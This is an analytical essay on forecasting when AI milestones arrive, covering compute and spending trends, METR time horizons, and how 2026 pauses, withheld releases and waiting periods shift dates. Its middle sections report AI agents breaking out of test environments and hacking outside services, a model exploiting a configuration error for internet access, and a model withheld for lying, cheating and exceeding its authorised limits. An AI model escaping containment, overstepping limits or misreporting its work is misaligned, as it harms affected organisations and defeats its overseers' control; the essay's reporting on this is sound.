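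Davidson acknowledges that his method leaves out how close current systems are to the goal, which many people would consider the most important evidence. A constant chance of success per trial is also unrealistic for a goal that takes several steps, because early trials cannot succeed. He tested models with sequential steps and found that after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does. For a game where the missing step is known, such as a way to search with hidden cards in poker, the simple model does not use that knowledge.

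### Forecasting the decision separately

A forecaster who knows a lab's plans can estimate when it will reach a milestone by counting researcher-years. Without that knowledge, the forecaster must first estimate whether a lab will try.

Suppose a well-funded lab has a 10% chance each year of taking on a game. The project lasts two years and succeeds 60% of the time. To win within five years, the lab must start within the first three. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so the chance of a win within five years is 60% of 27%, or about 16%. Once the lab has announced its project, the chance of a win within two years is 60%.

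So the forecast should jump from 16% over five years to 60% over two on the day of the announcement, even though no program has become stronger. In this example, knowing more about the lab's intentions would help more than knowing more about its technical prospects. If the lab were certain to succeed, the five-year figure would rise only to 27%, while doubling the yearly chance of an attempt, with success still at 60%, would raise it to 29%.

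The calculation assumes that a lab's decision to attempt a game is unrelated to its chance of success, but the history of the games suggests that the two are related. Suppose half of all games are ripe and half are not. Each year, labs attempt a ripe game with 18% probability and an unripe one with 2% probability, and they succeed in 65% of attempts at ripe games and 15% of attempts at unripe ones. Nine out of ten attempts will then be at ripe games, and 60% of all attempts will succeed, as before. But if a sponsor paid a lab to attempt a game picked at random, the chance of success would be only 40%. The success rate of past attempts is therefore a good guide to a lab's chances at a goal it has chosen itself, but it exaggerates what money would achieve for a goal that labs have passed over. A long wait with no attempt should also lower the forecaster's estimate of the chance that a game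 is ripe.

Many companies are already trying to build general AI, but how much they will spend is still uncertain. Models of general AI therefore forecast budgets instead of the chance that a developer makes an attempt.

### "AI and Compute" and its critics

"AI and Compute", which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in May 2018, found that training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The compute used for the largest results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. Better chips explained part of the rise, but the main causes were that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. An addendum found that between 1959 and 2012 compute had doubled about every two years, in line with the general improvement of computers.

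OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Ryan Carey, who wrote the cost analysis for AI Impacts, calculated when cost would force it to stop. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, and that the American government could spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of national income. If the trend continued from AlphaGo Zero's $10 million, the cost of an experiment would reach the company's limit in about four years and the government's in five or six. Much cheaper hardware might add another three or four years. Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to last five more years with existing hardware, a prediction Carey considered bold.

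The trend broke well before it reached either limit. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a check by Alex Lyzhov, who found that the largest model of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. Another three years at OpenAI's rate would have increased training compute more than a thousandfold. Davidson puts the cost of GPT-3 at about $4.6 million, which is no more than Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, although the two figures cover different things. Carey's ceilings were limits on what a developer could afford, but up to 2020 companies chose to spend far less.

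Garfinkel made a different criticism in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. He thought the rapid growth in compute was more naturally read as a sign that very capable AI would come later, though many people had taken it as a sign that it would come sooner. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings. Someone who had assumed that compute doubled every two years would have counted about three doublings over the same period and credited all the progress to them. If it took 18, each doubling produced about a sixth as much progress as that person believed. The rise was also harder to sustain than it had seemed, so progress might slow once budgets stopped growing.

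The same problem applies to AlphaGo. The more its lead came from Google's machines rather than new ideas, the less reason there was to expect another leap without another large increase in hardware.

### AlphaGo and the large-scale era

Sevilla and colleagues collected figures for 123 important AI systems, many more than OpenAI had used. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also found what looked like a second trend, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015. Large companies trained these systems with roughly a hundred times as much compute as ordinary research systems of the same date, though the paper's summaries range from ten times to a thousand. Compute for these systems then doubled about every ten months, while ordinary research systems continued on their earlier trend.

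If this division is right, the funded attempt at Go broke the trend in Go and also began a period in which company budgets set the scale of the largest AI projects. A forecaster tracking typical university research would have underestimated that scale by a factor of a hundred. The division would also explain why OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months and Lyzhov found one of more than two years. OpenAI's data ran from ordinary systems to the first very large ones, so the jump between the two groups looked like fast growth, while Lyzhov's data began after the jump.

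The evidence for a separate era is not strong. Sevilla and colleagues first sorted the systems by judgement and only later found a statistical rule that reproduced the sorting, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a shorter account of the same work, adds that changing the statistical threshold made little difference. However, when they looked only at systems that set a new record for compute, the growth rate was the same before and after September 2015, so by that measure AlphaGo did not mark a change of pace.

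### Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend

Garfinkel allowed that faster growth could bring general AI nearer in one case, if reaching some threshold of compute, such as the amount a human brain uses, were nearly enough to achieve it. He doubted that anyone could make this argument convincingly, but Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built a detailed version of it in 2020.

Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. She then estimated when developers would have that much. According to the summary in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the second estimate combined forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. She expected a developer to spend about $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and that amount to double about every two years until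 it approached 1% of the largest economy's output.

Cotra's spending forecast has held up well. Leading training runs cost about $500 million by early 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra and Davidson, who built a successor to her model in 2023, both came close on willingness to spend and the price of computing.

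Cotra's date was much less accurate than her spending forecast. She put the median in the early 2050s, and few people who expect current methods to succeed now think it will take that long. Her main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates put the improvement at about threefold a year. Over six years, her rate compounds to less than fivefold and the later one to about 730-fold. When John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer figures in 2025, its forecast for general AI moved from 2043 to about 2030.

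Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and her figure for algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Alexander notes that later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that the image recognition test was easy by then. Her forecast also shows the limits of relying on budgets alone. She predicted companies' investment reasonably well, but if current expectations are right, she was still off by about twenty years because she misjudged how much each unit of compute would achieve.

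### Bigger budgets and cheaper hardware

The compute used for AI can grow because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more compute. If both double, compute rises fourfold, and it is fair to credit each with half the growth, since each contributed one doubling.

In Carey's figures for 2012 to 2018, compute for the largest experiments rose tenfold about every year, and the price of computing fell tenfold every four to twelve years. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for between a twelfth and a quarter of the growth, and bigger budgets for the rest.

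OpenAI's spending on computing rose 1,700-fold from 2017 to 2026, or 2.3-fold a year, which gives a rough answer for the years since. Davidson estimated that the amount of computing a dollar buys grew about 1.5-fold a year from 1956 to 2020, and he expected about 1.3-fold a year afterwards. At those rates, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the growth in OpenAI's compute came from higher spending. The estimate is crude, because it uses general computing prices instead of what OpenAI paid, and the 2026 total includes the cost of serving customers.

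The cost of the single largest training run has grown much more slowly than total spending. It rose from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero to $500 million in a little over eight years, a 50-fold increase, or roughly 60% a year. Most of the new money went to experiments, other models and serving customers. A forecaster estimating a developer's willingness to spend therefore has to decide whether to count one training run or a whole research programme, since spending on the whole programme has risen more than thirty times as much.

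### How long it takes to spend more

In the game projects, money could turn into processors almost immediately, but at today's scale developers have to wait for somebody to build the data centres, power plants and chip factories. Edelman and Ho, in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, estimated how long:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
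| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for a major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a leading chip factory from scratch | 4–5 years |

OpenAI's expected spending of $50 billion in 2026 is already above the level at which chip factory capacity limits developers, and a further tenfold increase would need new factories. If investors want to see one scale of investment pay off before they commit to ten times as much, a lead time of six months hardly restrains growth, but a lead time of four and a half years limits it to about 1.7-fold a year, compared with OpenAI's recent 2.3-fold. Developers can grow faster only by ordering the next stage before they know whether the current one has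 paid off.

These delays also give outsiders more warning, since a company can't easily hide a power plant. A forecaster who follows construction can estimate the largest possible training runs two or three years ahead, but can't tell whether the developer will use the capacity for training.

Customers may also not pay enough to justify the investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent as a bet on uncertain returns, because many businesses are struggling to adopt AI and consumers' trust in it is low. If revenue falls short, companies may cut back sharply. Training compute, which has been growing about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

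### How much a slowdown would delay

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in the time a person would need, before a model fails at it half the time. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to it if spending on compute slowed. Their model has four steps:

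1. The time horizon depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. It rises as a power of that product, (A × C)^γ.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute of their own, E. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so it rises with the compute for experiments and falls as good ideas become harder to find.
3. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as E.
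4. If developers increase both kinds of compute at the same rate, g, the time horizon grows at the rate γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

If γ, λ and β stay the same, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Money then contributes in two ways, by paying for training and for the experiments that make training more efficient. This somewhat changes the lesson of Cotra's error, since the fast algorithmic progress she missed may have come partly from larger budgets.

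Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes built using much the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a power law across about four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they consider the evidence consistent with the forecasting model but not decisive.

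They then used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported by the news site The Information in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If larger models bring smaller gains, as the levelling-off suggested, the delays grow, and even one-week tasks at 50% come seven years late instead of two.

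The same rule suggests that if budgets stopped growing, compute would still grow as hardware became cheaper, but at only about a quarter to a third of its recent rate at OpenAI. A doubling time of seven months would stretch to about two years.

These dates depend on assumptions that may already be failing. The model holds only if time horizons and compute have grown steadily together, but Alexander points to a faster rise in time horizons from about 2024, when developers began letting models spend more compute on thinking before they answer. If such gains continue, more milestones will arrive before 2028 and the slowdown will delay fewer of them. In the model, compute is also the only limit on research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizons by 45%, compared with 50% before. They did not allow for AI systems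 doing enough research to make up for a shortage of chips. If that happens before budgets flatten, the delays could largely disappear.

The two dates for one-month tasks are more useful reported separately than averaged. The date is 2029 if compute keeps its old pace and 2033 if it follows OpenAI's projections. A forecaster who thinks these cases equally likely could average the dates and report 2031, but neither case predicts that year. Readers who have both dates and their conditions can check OpenAI's spending in 2028 to see which date to believe.

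## How company decisions move the dates of general AI milestones

Even if OpenAI spends exactly what it has projected, it could reach a milestone months earlier or later depending on which goals it pursues, how it splits its computers between research and customers, whether it stops training after an accident, and whether it releases what it has built. OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, made decisions of all these kinds in 2025 and 2026, and outsiders can roughly estimate the length of several of the resulting delays.

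### Goals and the division of compute

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail. As with Dota 2, OpenAI named a goal that it didn't yet know how to reach. The date is an ambition, so it is weak evidence of when such a system will become feasible, but forecasters can learn from it what OpenAI intends to fund. This choice of goal matters more than most because a system that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors.

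Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "AI and Compute" at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, opposes the extreme version of this goal, in which models build their successors with no human involved. In a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he says this may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to allow. He also notes that companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. OpenAI's automated researcher could work under supervision, so OpenAI's goal doesn't strictly conflict with Amodei's position.

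Companies also choose how to divide computing between research and customers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing the year before, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. If serving customers came to take half of the budget, research would get 30% less than under the old split. With the budget growing 2.3-fold a year, research would reach any given amount of compute about five months later, and anyone who tracked only total spending would miss the delay. But customers' payments help fund later research, so a company that cut computing for its products to speed up research might lose the time it had gained.

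Safety research competes for the same resources. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI said it was devoting more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Without figures for how much compute it moved, nobody outside the company can estimate how many weeks this might delay a milestone.

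### Pauses in training

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to deployment (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned runs were still on hold. OpenAI says it restarted its largest run on 28 August. In a post that month, it wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

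In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* has the company's statement). The public learned of this only on Friday 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who dated the resumption by the announcement would have put the pause at 33 days instead of 11.

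Anthropic's agents gained access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems, and in August the company paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement of 30 November that the delay was "at least six weeks, from November to January". He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

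Outsiders can't check this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

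### Withheld releases

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was meant to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release it. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for OpenAI's safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised limits and in reporting its work to users (Veja, *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*).

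OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a better top model. The true delay may be shorter, because GPT-6.2 Astra could well be stronger than GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic kept Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, from general release between February and June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

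A developer that withholds a model can still study it and perhaps use it for research. Withholding it therefore postpones the achievement date but may have little effect on when somebody builds a system that meets the milestone. If a company built a general AI and kept it secret, as DeepMind at first did with AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, it could delay the achievement date for as long as it chose.

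| Decision | Length of delay | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Its announcement on 18 August |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | Its announcement three weeks after restarting |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | About two to seven weeks | Planned month and date of the next release |
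| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About four months | Amodei's later account |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks | Prospectus and Amodei's essay |

### Weeks against "an extra year or two"

Amodei has called for a much longer slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time well, he wrote, they could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose halting training. His plan would start with independent evaluators working inside each company, then set common limits among companies in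 democratic countries, and then attempt an agreement with authoritarian governments.

OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days. Even if each day of pausing had delayed general AI by a full day, the pauses would have to be about 15 times as long to delay it by one year and about 29 times as long to delay it by two.

A one-day pause probably delays a milestone by less than a day, though, since other work continues. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, has modelled several slowdowns, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the results for two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and the second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. He estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would set the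 milestones back by a median of two or three days, and he thinks this is slightly too low.

A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new AI model to improve future ones, carries more weight in the model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping it throughout the period of fast progress would delay automated AI research by about two weeks and automated white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, that wait would delay automated AI research by about two months and automated white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

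Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, gets a longer delay from a simpler calculation. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the point where people lose control, so waiting 14 days at each generation adds 84 days. He generously assumes that nothing advances during a wait. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is within Amodei's year or two. On Lifland's numbers, the same waits would fall well short of that. The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how much a company can achieve with its older models while the newest one sits idle, which nobody has measured. Lifland also stresses that his medians come from very wide distributions.

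### Forecasts that answer different questions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. This makes pauses and laws easy to account for, because the group can add the delay each one causes to the full-speed date. The full-speed date, which is the headline figure, is not a prediction of what will happen if companies slow down.

Other forecasts include delays caused by developers' decisions. Metaculus asks when a general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced, so a pause in development or a withheld release would make the answer later. The date also depends on whether a company chooses to attempt the tests in the definition. One test for a "weakly general" system is to explore every room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. The fuller definition requires a robot that can assemble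 a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts, and of "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting contests, about an AI system better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists first estimate the probability that most of them will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimate the year in which most will agree, assuming that this happens.

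| Forecast | Date | What has to happen | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's baseline, November 2026 | 2027 | AI begins to improve AI explosively | Companies go as fast as is feasible |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 (weakly general), October 2032 (general) | One system passes listed tests and somebody announces it | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Most of the panel agrees that the system exists | It happens before 2100 |

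Mowshowitz gives Kokotajlo's date in *AI #194*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, and attributes Kokotajlo's change of view to a METR report on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The institute's panel answered some months before that report came out.

These dates differ by more than twenty years. Part of the gap is real disagreement about the technology, as between a forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 and one who expects general AI in 2050. But the wording of the question can also move a single forecaster's date by years. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, at full speed, a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 65% by the end of 2032. She also sees an even chance that companies or governments will slow progress by two years. Asked for the full-speed date, she answers 2030. Asked when the milestone will actually arrive,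 she has to average the two cases, which gives a 35% chance by the end of 2030 (half of 50% plus half of 20%) and 57.5% by the end of 2032. Her even-odds date is therefore early 2032. Asked when it will be announced, she answers 2033 if she expects the developer to wait a year.

The institute's condition also makes its date earlier, for a different reason. The median expert gives only an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 at all. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of general AI by 2050 with the condition removed is nearer 40% than 50%, and the even-odds date must be later. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people.)

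The conditions also change what counts as a mistake. If companies slow down by a year and a milestone arrives a year after the AI Futures date, the AI Futures forecast was accurate on its own terms, while a Metaculus forecaster who named the same date was wrong. Because conditional forecasters can blame a slowdown when a milestone comes late, they need to estimate the slowdown without using the miss as evidence. By Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's pretraining delay would account for a few days. Mowshowitz warns against the opposite error of treating a prediction as discredited because the event hasn't happened by its median date. When forecasts are well calibrated, half of all events happen after their median dates.

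### When a competitor gets there first

Each of these delays slows only one company, so whether the world's first general AI arrives later depends on how far behind the next company is.

If the company closest to a milestone pauses its work and its nearest rival keeps its pace, the milestone is delayed by the length of the pause or by the rival's lag, whichever is shorter. A pause by a company that isn't leading doesn't change the date. For example, if the leader would reach the milestone in 24 months and its nearest rival in 27, a one-year pause by the leader delays the milestone by three months, because the rival gets there first. A one-month pause delays it by one month, and the leader still gets there first.

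DeepMind's nearest rivals in Go were probably a few years from beating Lee Sedol, so its decision could move the date by that much. When rivals are closer, one company's decision can move the date less. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The pauses of 2026 were short enough for a leading company to stay ahead, so if OpenAI was in the lead, they may have delayed the milestone by about as much as they delayed OpenAI. If OpenAI had stopped for a year, the milestone would probably have come only a few months later, because a rival would have reached it first.

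The months after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra show how small the gaps between leading developers are. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the older GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). When GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, it scored 62 on that index, against 65 for Fable 5.2, 60 for Carbon and about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Before then, customers could already buy something better than GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's rivals. The rivals had surely begun those models before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the release dates reflected their own schedules more than a response to the cancellation.

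The companies reason this way too. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August of a great urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". Decker (2026) writes in *Three Points About AI Safety* that a lead lets a company delay when something looks risky. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up, and he expects companies would then take more risks.

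Scott Alexander has argued against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the position that anyone at a leading company who thinks it is endangering the world should stop and say so publicly. His first choice, as quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause that every company and government joins, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he would have those companies build quickly and spend their lead on safety. Vitalik (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that people who simply want their side to win would follow the same plan in practice. If every company follows it, each will keep going because it believes the others won't stop, and forecasters can treat full speed as the likely case.

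The simple rule about rivals may understate the effect of one company stopping. Trailing developers learn from the leader, partly by training their models on the outputs of its models (distillation). If the leader stopped, they would have less to copy and could slow down too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei thinks when measured by the ability to advance the frontier rather than follow it. On that view, a halt by the American companies alone would gain more than 6 to 12 months.

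### Slowing down together

If the American companies all stopped together, their nearest competitor would be Chinese, and by Amodei's figures the milestone could first be reached up to 6 to 12 months later. Only an agreement that included China could reliably gain the year or two he wants. Lifland concludes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short to allow that.

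The prospects for an agreement are mixed. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind backed Amodei's September essay, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The United States and China have since set up a line for reporting incidents. Amodei considers some forms of coordination legally difficult, so companies may also need government support to agree on limits.

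*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" and asks for American legislation instead. The waiting period it proposes might work without China's participation. Lifland estimates that it would slow American companies by at most five months. If they lead Chinese companies by 6 to 12 months, an American company would probably still reach the milestone first, and the law would delay the first achievement by nearly the full length of the slowdown. With a slowdown of a year or two imposed only on American companies, a Chinese company would probably reach the milestone first, before the slowdown ended.

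Lifland and his colleagues would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Under that plan, the date of general AI would depend on how the negotiations went, so a forecaster would have to estimate their outcome.
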